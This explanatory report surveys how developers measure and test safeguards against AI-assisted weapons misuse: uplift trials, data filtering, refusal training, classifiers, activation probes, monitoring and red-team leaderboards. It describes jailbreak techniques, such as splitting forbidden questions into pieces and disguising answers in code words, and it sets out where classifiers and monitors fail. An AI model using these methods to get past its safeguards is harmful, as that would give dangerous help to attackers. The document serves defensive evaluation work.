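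Anthropic has not repeated the trial for every new model. Its February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 reused the Opus 4 result, because Anthropic was already giving all its strongest models ASL-3 protections and saved the trial for weaker models whose tier was in doubt. In September it said it might also skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier. Skipping trials that are unlikely to change the decision saves money, but the 63% figure is for a model from May 2025, and the same trial might give a very different result with models from late 2026.

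In the much larger Amazon trial, Gupta and colleagues collected plans from 527 participants across the four kinds of weapon. Most had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Each received an attacker profile, a budget and a goal. One group planned with only the internet, and a second had an unreleased Amazon model from the start. A third planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second day, so the researchers could separate help with writing a plan from help with improving one. The experts who graded the plans did not know which participants had used the model.

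The researchers decided beforehand to count uplift as material only if the improvement was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scale, for both new and revised plans. Only radiological weapons met these criteria. Amazon then added adversarial examples to the model's training and updated its content moderation. In a second trial, the model no longer met the same criteria. The first trial measured inherent risk, and the second measured the risk that remained with the safeguards in place.

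Requiring an effect in both kinds of plan makes false alarms less likely, but a developer choosing safeguards should worry more about missing a real effect. With chemical weapons, for instance, the model helped people improve the operational side of plans they had already written, but this did not count as material uplift.

The radiological result also fits poorly with Anthropic's decision to give such weapons a low priority. The written plans may have improved without the materials becoming easier to get, but the experts also graded the steps for acquiring materials, so this explanation is not fully convincing.

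Trials with experts address the threat from better-resourced teams. Anthropic had PhD-level scientists use Opus 4.6 to write protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus. The protocols contained an average of 5.6 critical failures, above the minimum of 1.8 that Anthropic had decided would let it rule out the higher level of danger.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported an exercise on a defensive problem, protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Five biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to work on it. The two teams with plant-disease specialists scored slightly higher than the three without, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' submissions apart. All the teams had the model, so the exercise could not measure uplift directly. But it suggested that a capable generalist with a good model can perform nearly as well as a specialist,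 which matters for a threshold based on scarce specialists.

### A trial in a real laboratory

All of these participants produced documents. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, instead tested whether novices could do the physical work. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory over eight weeks. The tasks modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

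Participants had no instructor and no written protocol. They had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, but could try each task as often as they liked. The main measure was whether they completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three.

The models did help with parts of the work. In cell culture, 69% of the people with models succeeded, against 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group than of the other group reached the step. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on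 a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

That range includes both a slight hindrance and a large benefit. The researchers had expected about 19% of the control group and 40% of the model group to finish. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence that the effect on novices in mid-2025 was not huge, but it only weakly rules out a moderate one.

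The result still surprised specialists. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had surveyed 77 people beforehand, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong track records. Hong and colleagues report that the forecast was that 27% of the model group and 12% of the controls would complete the core tasks. According to METR, several people lowered their risk estimates somewhat after seeing the outcome.

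*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes an earlier pilot with ChatGPT o1 and people who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The pilot was too small to produce statistically significant results, but its designers also considered practical skill one of the main barriers for novices.

### Why plans and practice diverge

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices many of the models used in the laboratory study and set them biology problems to solve at a computer. Novices with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without them, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. The different result in the laboratory must therefore come largely from the tasks and how people used the models, rather than from weaker models.

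Scoring accounts for some of it, because a grader gives partial credit for a plan, but a real project fails if any essential step fails. Consider a hypothetical project in which three steps depend on knowledge and two on manual skill. Without a model, a novice has a 50% chance of completing each knowledge step and a 20% chance of completing each manual one. A model raises the chance on each knowledge step to 90% and doesn't change the manual ones. The average chance per step rises from 38% to 62%, which resembles the gain in Anthropic's trial. The chance of completing all five steps rises from 0.5% to about 3%. The risk has risen almost sixfold, but the novice still nearly always fails. Similarly, every participant in Anthropic's trial made critical errors, despite the 63% average.

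Hands-on skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy or keeping a sample free of contamination, are hard to learn from text. They depend on tacit knowledge, which people usually pick up by watching and practising. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

Novices also struggle to notice when a model is wrong. In the DNA task, people who used models ordered supplies sooner, but the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials, so these people were no more likely to order the right ones. Newer models still make such errors. The people who tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. A laboratory trial with novices therefore cannot show how much a model would help a trained biologist.

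Part of the gap may come from inexperience with the models. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants with model access never uploaded a picture of their work. In the computer-based study, models working alone often outperformed the novices they were assisting. A determined attacker might learn to use the models better, so a trial can underestimate the real-world effect, as METR warns. But the laboratory trial also made the task easier by supplying the building, equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention.

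### How the threat model steers safeguards

Anthropic expects a biological weapons project to take months, and a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or longer. It therefore gives priority to jailbreaks that work across the whole subject and leave the model's answers accurate and detailed, over those that work for only one question or make the model noticeably less competent. It likewise pays outside testers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and less for narrower ones.

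The assumption also makes brief failures tolerable. Anthropic had predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. If they were available on one day in ten, at random, an attacker who needed 30 consultations, each depending on the results of the last, would wait about ten days for each, or about 300 days in total. An attacker who could ask everything in one session would wait about ten days. The need to come back after each setback protects the public here, since anyone can type dozens of questions in an afternoon.

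Anthropic acknowledges that it might be wrong, and that someone could get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out unaided. In that case, a narrow or short-lived jailbreak could do as much damage as a universal one, and closing the account or fixing the flaw the next day would be too late. The developer would have to rely much more on blocking the first attempt, vetting users or keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. Anthropic notes that its classifiers are also meant to block short requests and that many jailbreaks make the model's answers worse, but it has less confidence in its safeguards in this scenario.

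The trials give the assumption some support, at least for novices using the models of 2025. Every plan made over two days with Opus 4 had critical errors. In the laboratory, participants who had access to models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or roughly 850 each over the trial, and about 95% of them still did not finish the core tasks. "Dozens" of queries therefore looks like an underestimate for such novices.

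The assumption has weaker support for trained scientists, who can correct a flawed plan themselves, and that support will weaken further as models make fewer mistakes. Anthropic's two-day trial is a rough test of the single-session scenario. Repeating it with current models, and reporting critical errors as well as the average score, would show whether the assumption still holds.

### Capabilities gained after the assessment

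AI agents carry out a series of steps on their own, which complicates counting queries because one instruction to an agent may replace many questions to a chatbot. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes agents that can increasingly run some biological design work themselves, where earlier models could only explain how to use the software. An assessment that tested only the chatbot would miss this, even if the agent used the same underlying model.

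Laboratory trials are too slow to keep up with such changes. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up, according to METR, and companies released four new frontier models while it was running. The METR post proposes running large trials about twice a year, with quicker tests for each model in between. If a trial showed more danger than expected, the developer would tighten the safeguards on models it had already released. The post limits this proposal to releases that a developer can reverse, which excludes open-weight models.

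## Controlled tests of individual safeguards

Once a developer knows which attackers it is worried about, it has to find out how well each safeguard stops them. In a controlled test, the developer runs the same attacks with and without one safeguard, or trains models that differ only in that safeguard.

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey of frontier developers' practice, covers five measures: filtering pre-training data, training the model further after pre-training, monitoring the deployed model, controlling access to it, and evaluating the model before release. The evaluation informs the design of the other safeguards and the conditions of release. Developers vary widely in how much they disclose, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so outsiders know far more about some companies' safeguards than others'. FAR.AI, which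 tests the safeguards of leading models, found in its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that robustness to widely available jailbreaks varied substantially between providers and between subjects, so a good result at one company is weak evidence about another's safeguards.

### Filtering the training data

A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pre-training, when it learns to predict text in an enormous collection of documents, many of them from the web. If the developer first removes the documents about dangerous biology, the model may never learn the material, in which case a jailbreak can't extract it.

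*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the data and some on filtered versions. The filter first kept every document that contained too few terms from a keyword list, which was about 92% of them. A small text classifier then scored the rest and discarded those above a threshold. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the keyword list had flagged.

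The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about hazardous biology when they had to assess possible answers one at a time, without seeing the alternatives. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop. They also remained substantially resistant to relearning the missing knowledge when the researchers trained them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text that had been removed. Safeguards added after pre-training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training. One of these, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful topics, and it quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmless general text. Data filtering is therefore especially useful for open-weight models, which anyone can fine-tune.

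Filtering did not stop models from using the missing information when they were given a passage that contained it, so a search tool could make up for much of what the developer had removed. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could run the same search without the model, which limits the uplift. Circuit breaking did stop models from using the passage. But none of the defences tested, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the passage.

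These models were much smaller than frontier ones, and the questions tested knowledge of facts related to weapons, not the ability to make them. The retraining attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so the experiment doesn't show what a well-funded team could do. A more capable model might also work out some of the missing facts from related science.

Filtering is also hard to get right. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes filtering experiments as expensive, prone to error and slow to give feedback. A developer that filters too much may not find out until it has paid for the training run, and the model will have lost some legitimate biology. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for models that a company hosts itself. The company could keep the sensitive material in a database and let the model consult it only for trusted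 users. They also noted in 2025 that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering their data, but none had explained precisely what it removed or how it had checked the result.

### Training the model to refuse

After pre-training, developers train the model on examples of good and bad responses, including refusals of harmful requests. This safety fine-tuning requires no separate system and applies to every subject. But it mostly changes how the model uses its knowledge without removing it, so a disguised harmful request may still succeed.

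Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, measured how much refusal training helps against people trying to get round it. They ran a sample of attacks written by human red teamers on versions of Claude with and without the training. About 16% of the attacks worked without it, and about 14% worked with it. Both figures are low, probably because many red teamers had reworded their questions so heavily that the answers were no longer harmful. Still, the training stopped only about one in eight of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

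Another of their tests used 5,681 automatically generated jailbreak attempts. The researchers had already discarded attempts that failed on a model without refusal training, so nearly all of these should have worked on such a model. Refusal training stopped 14% of them. The two estimates are close, which is reassuring because the attacks came from different sources.

The tests don't cover people who simply make a harmful request. Refusal training probably stops most of them, and an impulsive novice may well give up after a refusal. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) concludes that current training techniques are not robust enough against determined attackers, and turns to separate monitoring systems instead.

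### Constitutional Classifiers

A developer can update a classifier guard without retraining the model it protects. To train one, the developer needs many examples of what to block, but real weapons requests are scarce. Anthropic therefore has language models generate examples from its written rules, as Sharma and colleagues describe.

1. Staff write a "constitution", a list in plain language of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals.
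2. A model without refusal training writes questions covering both lists, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. Other programs multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. A language model also invents new attacks.
4. Engineers fine-tune language models on these examples, together with ordinary harmless text. One of the resulting classifiers checks what the user sends, and another checks what the model produces.

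The permitted list is essential for keeping down wrongful refusals. Without it, a classifier might treat any mention of chemistry as a warning sign.

The output classifier gives a new score at every token, estimating whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score crosses a threshold, the system stops the answer. Users can therefore read an answer as it appears, without waiting for a check at the end.

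The human attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against refusal training alone. Adding the prototype's input classifier cut their success rate to 2%, and adding its output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service, which made it unusable.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version from smaller models, with a much longer list of permitted content. They trained it to block only chemical weapons material. It reduced the success rate of the automatically generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%.

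The small rise in refusals represents only about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. It also depends on the narrow subject. Under the prototype's broader rules, a system built with the same improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic. The 4.4% success rate covers only attacks that were fixed in advance.

### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers got round the original design by exploiting the separation between its input and output classifiers. In a reconstruction attack, the user breaks a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces, such as lines scattered through a computer program, and tells the model to reassemble them. In an output obfuscation attack, the user has the model answer in code, for instance by calling chemicals "food flavorings". The output classifier then receives only a passage about flavourings,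 because the key to the code is in the user's message.

These tricks make the model less capable. On a test of PhD-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, 49% under one such attack and 32% under another. That helps the defender, but the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a disguise that lowers the score less.

Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which scores the output together with the input. It was harder to bypass but took about 50% more compute to run than the original pair of classifiers. The researchers then reduced the compute it needed in two steps.

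They began with a cascade, in which a small classifier screens everything and passes only suspicious conversations to a larger one. Next they replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. A probe takes the model's activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing text, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on one mid-sized open model, against 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

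Training a probe is tricky because each label covers a whole conversation, while the probe has to give a score at every token. If two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to discuss nerve agents, ordinary training would push the score for the shared paragraph towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted each token's error in proportion to exp(*z*/τ), where *z* is the probe's current score at that token and τ is a constant. This weighting gives very little influence to tokens that score as harmless and heavily penalises confident false alarms in harmless conversations. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would not trigger a block.

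In the production version, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. For those conversations, the final score weights the probe's score at 55% and the classifier's at 45%. The table compares Cunningham and colleagues' four systems. A high-risk jailbreak here is one that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

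| System | Computing cost, relative to the original design | High-risk jailbreaks found per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design (separate input and output classifiers) | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 28% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Production version (probe, then classifier) | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

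The clearest gain is in computing overhead, which Anthropic estimates at roughly 1% if it runs the system on Claude Opus 4 traffic. The improvement in refusals is smaller than the 87% drop Anthropic reports, which compares 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. The researchers' own rebuilt version of the original design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the cascade without a probe refused less than the production version.

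The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. Testers found one high-risk jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts on the production version. They would have found about four at the original design's rate, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Attackers' tools have also improved since then, as Anthropic showed when its automated red teaming matched its bug-bounty participants.

### Why most flags are wrong

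Serious misuse is so rare that even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. In a made-up example, 100 of 100 million conversations are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. It flags 95 harmful conversations and about 50,000 harmless ones, so only about 0.2% of its flags are correct (95 ÷ 50,095).

How the developer can respond to a flag depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Refusing one harmless conversation in 2,000 is tolerable, particularly if the user still gets some kind of answer. For example, Anthropic passes blocked biology requests for Claude Fable 5 to a less capable model (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Closing 50,000 innocent people's accounts to stop 95 dangerous conversations would be much harder to defend.

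Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the classifier would then miss more harmful conversations. It is usually better to review the flagged conversations more closely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a slower and more accurate system confirms 95% of the correct flags and only 1% of the false ones. That leaves about 90 harmful conversations and 500 harmless ones, so about 15% of the remaining flags are correct. If a human investigator needs ten minutes per case, checking all the original flags would take more than 8,000 hours, while checking the remaining ones would take about 100.

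Screening with a lightweight first stage also saves computing power, because the more compute-intensive classifier runs on only a small part of the traffic. The developer can make the first stage very sensitive because it only escalates conversations and does not refuse them. Anthropic's probe escalates about 110 times as many conversations as the full system refuses.

The drawback is that the closer review never gets the conversations that the initial screen misses. If the screen catches 98% of harmful conversations and the review confirms 95% of those, the cascade catches about 93%, which is less than either stage would catch alone. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the screening threshold in their two-classifier cascade low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from Anthropic's internal red teaming.

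### Probes for cyber misuse

In computer security, defenders' and attackers' requests overlap, which makes harmful prompts harder to classify. Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained probes to detect prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash that sought help with cyberattacks. Their best probes did about as well as asking Gemini itself to classify the prompt, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. They also built a cascade that works differently from Anthropic's. It classifies prompts with very high probe scores as harmful and those with very low scores as harmless, and sends only the uncertain cases to a language model. When the language model handled about 8% of prompts, the cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the margin of uncertainty was wide.

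Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. A probe that averages over a whole prompt can miss one harmful sentence in a large file of ordinary code. Kramár and colleagues got better results by using the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average, and Google has since deployed probes of this kind on Gemini. But the researchers acknowledge that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt to the defence.

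*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, November 2026) reports the newest of these results, from a probe built at Reflection AI for the company's Beam model. The probe keeps a running summary of the conversation, so each score depends on earlier messages as well as the current token. The researchers also labelled each part of a conversation separately. If the model refuses a harmful request, only the request is labelled harmful, so the probe can raise an alert at the request and drop it when the model responds safely.

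The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful segments in the test set, compared with 72.7% for a separate language model that checked the text. The probe reduced the system's maximum tokens per second by only 0.6%, although it needed an extra chip. When the researchers replayed recorded attacks on Beam, the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%.

The comparison with the text monitor is impressive, because developers have mostly treated probes as a less accurate option that needs less compute. But the researchers set the alert threshold so that up to 5% of harmless sessions could trigger it, a hundred times the share of traffic that Anthropic's production system refuses. They chose difficult harmless sessions, so the rate on everyday traffic should be much lower. A language model supplied the labels, so the 93.1% measures agreement with that model's judgement. The replay also used recorded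 attacks, so the attackers could not respond to the probe.

### Monitoring stored traffic

In addition to real-time guards, Anthropic runs classifiers over stored traffic, mainly to find jailbreaks that people are using and to estimate how often new ones appear. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains that these classifiers can outperform real-time guards because they have looser limits on time and computing power.

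The obvious weakness is that the user already has the answer. This matters more for a break-in to a computer network, which may be over within two days, than for a weapons project that takes months, where finding the user after two days still cuts off most of the help.

Anthropic sensibly tests this layer by running its monitoring classifiers on the traffic of people in its bug bounty programme, who have permission to try to get past the real-time guards. The company knows who the attackers are, so it can count how many the monitor catches. The result may overstate how well the monitor works, because bounty hunters have no reason to hide, whereas a careful weapon maker might spread a few well-disguised questions over several weeks.

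Monitoring catches some misuse in deployment. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted over about eight months, though a detection rate cannot be calculated from such a list.

### Accounts, identity checks and exemptions

Looking at a whole account helps distinguish misuse from false flags, because several flags on one account are far stronger evidence of misuse than the same number spread across different accounts. As an invented example, suppose a harmless customer has 30 conversations, each with a 0.05% chance of triggering a false flag. If these flags come at random, the customer has about a 1.5% chance of getting at least one, but only about one chance in two million of getting three or more. Someone working on a weapon, whose conversations the classifier catches 95% of the time, would usually have three flags within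 three or four conversations.

False flags are concentrated among virologists, toxicologists and security engineers, whose ordinary work resembles misuse. Such a customer might get three in an afternoon. A developer that automatically closed accounts based on such flags would lock out many of the people who use the model for protective research.

For this reason, developers exempt some users from some safeguards. Anthropic lets customers with a legitimate business need use models without the real-time classifiers, after staff check whether the organisation is genuine and complies with Anthropic's policies, and how well it protects its information. Anthropic has since added a verification programme that gives life scientists more permissive safeguards.

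Vetting is hard to test because there is no large collection of applicants whose true intentions are known. A developer could have testers apply under false identities and count how many get through, but this would miss employees who are honest when vetted and become dangerous later. An attacker who steals an exempt customer's access key doesn't need a jailbreak, so Anthropic pays outside firms to watch for leaked keys and for markets that sell them. A ban works only until the person opens another account, so its effectiveness depends on how well the company checks identities.

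### When layers add up

Developers often justify using several imperfect safeguards by comparing them to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers the holes in the one before. The argument holds only if the safeguards fail in different cases.

Suppose that each of two layers misses 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, only 1% of attacks get past both (0.1 × 0.1). If they miss exactly the same attacks, 10% get through and the second layer adds nothing. When each layer misses a share *p* of attacks and the correlation between their failures is *r*, the share that gets past both is *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 10% and *r* at 0.5, 5.5% of attacks get past both, more than five times what a developer would estimate by assuming independence.

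Cunningham and colleagues provide the best direct evidence on combining different kinds of safeguards. On about 7,000 exchanges from human red teaming, their probe's scores were less correlated with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. It seems to help that the probe works from the model's activations and the classifier from the text, even though the researchers trained both on much the same examples.

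*Deep Ignorance* found that data filtering held up against retraining and circuit breaking held up against a passage placed in the prompt, so the combination withstood either attack alone. It failed when an attacker used both methods together. Layers whose failures show low correlation on past attacks may therefore still fail together on a new one, because an attacker will look for whatever gets past every layer at once.

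The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes emerging practice in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025). This includes early attempts to estimate residual risk from how well the controls work together, as well as from each control's own results. Such an estimate requires knowing how often the output classifier catches attacks that got past the input classifier. In Sharma and colleagues' test of the prototype, it caught about three-quarters of them, reducing the success rate from 2% to 0.5%.

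Some failures affect several layers without any clever attack. While people were testing that prototype, a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the output. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its biology filters had been off for a large set of contractors' conversations, 133 million of them according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Testing the classifiers on their own would not have revealed either problem.

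## Adversarial tests of the whole system

Some faults, such as a filter left switched off, show up only when all the safeguards run together, so developers and outside testers also attack the assembled system, usually through the interface customers use. They start with a list of harmful requests that the model should never answer, a budget of time or money, and a method of grading the answers. Changing any of these can change how strong the same system looks.

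### Attempts, hours and dollars

The simplest measure is the share of single attempts that succeed. The testing company Gray Swan publishes these rates for some of the newest models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In November 2026, attempts to get help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon.

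These rates depend on the attacks as much as on the model. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* tested 15 models with single messages and then with longer, iterative conversations. Single messages succeeded about equally often against Claude Opus 4.5 (2.2%) and GPT-5.4 (2.7%), but in longer conversations the rates rose to 11.2% and 24.7%. Three Amazon models were harder to break in longer conversations than with single messages, so there is no simple way to convert single-message rates into rates for longer conversations.

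An average success rate also hides large differences between attackers. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. Only 1,179 people had any success, and they averaged 133 successes each. If everyone had sent the average of about 1,260 messages, and each message had been equally likely to succeed, almost everyone would have succeeded at least once. Many of those who never succeeded may have given up after a few tries, but skill probably explains much of the difference. A developer worried about determined attackers should focus more on the best participants than on the average.

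A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on any of these tests. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore combines how often a model refuses harmful requests, some of which use common attacks, with how often it answers harmless requests on the same subjects. It tests closed models as their developers serve them, and open-weight models without separate safety classifiers.

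The second measure is how many hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. This fits the threat model for biological weapons better than the first measure does, because an attacker developing such a weapon needs a method that keeps working. The third is the cost of the model access that an automated search needs to find a universal jailbreak. This is easier to reproduce than expert hours, because other testers can run the same software, while experts differ in how they work.

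A safety case can use all three, but for different claims. Expert hours are most useful for the central claim that an attacker cannot get sustained help, because the developer can compare them with the skill and patience of the attackers in its threat model. The single-attempt rate helps support the claim that monitoring will catch attackers. At 2.9% per attempt, an attacker without a universal jailbreak would fail about 33 times for every success, and each failure gives the developer a chance to notice the account. That rate no longer applies once the attacker has a universal jailbreak. A price of a few hundred dollars can defeat a safety case, because almost any attacker could pay it, while a high price is convincing only to the extent that testers searched thoroughly for cheaper attacks.

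### Expert testing by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the safeguards of most leading developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that AISI's red team found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The jailbroken systems gave answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

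The effort required to break the safeguards had increased. An expert broke one leading system in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. Another, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new attack. Both tests concerned biological misuse. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

This fortyfold increase is some of the best public evidence that safeguards have improved, but it comes from one test on each of two systems. Davies (2025), who leads the red team, called hours a "pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks* and said that the team had developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress. If the testers got faster between the two tests, the hours understate how much the safeguards improved. A figure of seven hours also goes out of date as attacks improve, even if the developer changes nothing.

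The protection was also narrow. One model Davies described took about five hours to break on biological requests but about 10 minutes on other harmful ones. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. More capable models were not much harder to break. In data from a competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, scores on a science test accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences. A developer therefore cannot cite another company's seven-hour result, or its own result in biology, as evidence about its safeguards against hacking.

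AISI's results from 2026 are mixed. In February, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the red team had taken about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT. That is much longer than the 10 minutes Davies had given for subjects outside biology, so at least one developer seems to have extended serious protection to cybersecurity.

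### Bug bounties

Government red teams have limited staff, so companies also pay outsiders to look for jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* runs continuously. Participants apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and get free access to a model with the same classifiers as the company's most advanced public one. They try to make it answer a fixed set of harmful biology questions (eight in the 2026 rounds), and Anthropic pays more for more detailed and accurate answers. The top award rose from $15,000 in an early round to $25,000 and later to $35,000. The increase may mean that jailbreaks have become harder to find, or only that Anthropic wants to attract better testers.

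OpenAI has set a stricter condition for its top prize. Its *Bio bug bounty*, for ChatGPT agent, offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got answers to all ten questions. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same amount for answers to all five questions in a new set, in a fresh conversation and without triggering moderation. OpenAI could give smaller awards for partial success, and it would be wise to do so, because a jailbreak that worked on four of the five questions could still be very useful to a weapon maker.

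Definitions of a "universal" jailbreak differ. OpenAI's bounties require a jailbreak to work on every question, while FAR.AI counts one as universal if it works on three-quarters of the requests in a subject. A company using the stricter standard could truthfully report that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, even if someone had found one that met FAR.AI's definition.

### Automated red teaming

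The October 2026 update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* compares an automated red-teaming system with the bounties the company ran on its biological classifiers between April and September. The comparison used the same eight questions on three generations of production classifiers, or 24 pairings. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of them and equalled it in the remaining one. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks or months.

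This makes it practical to attack every new classifier thoroughly before release. It also shows that in nearly every pairing, a stronger attack existed than any the bounty participants had submitted, even though they had plenty of time and were offered a large reward. A developer that relied on the bounty alone would have overestimated its safeguards.

The comparison is limited evidence of robustness because it is relative. Anthropic reported which side did better but not how much harmful detail the winning attacks extracted, so the system may have obtained complete answers or only slightly better fragments. The 24 results are also not fully independent, since an attack that works on one question will often work on others. An outside attacker with similar software might match the system's speed, but would have to send as many suspicious requests without losing the account.

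### FAR.AI's leaderboard

AISI and the bounties use skilled people to find the strongest attacks they can, while FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* measures how well models withstand attacks that are easy to come by. Its researchers wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. They then collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. Software assembled 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500.

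Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per subject. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 others. If it again worked on at least half, they tried it on all 72.

In July 2026, the random attacks included 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 500 attacks the red-teamer chose, 385 were universal for Grok and 231 for Gemini. None of the 1,500 attacks was universal for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

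FAR.AI's headline costs, $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, are averages that spread the cost of the random search over all the jailbreaks it found. A real attacker needs only one, so FAR.AI also estimated what an attacker with its software would spend to find a first universal jailbreak and confirm that it was reliable.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
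|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

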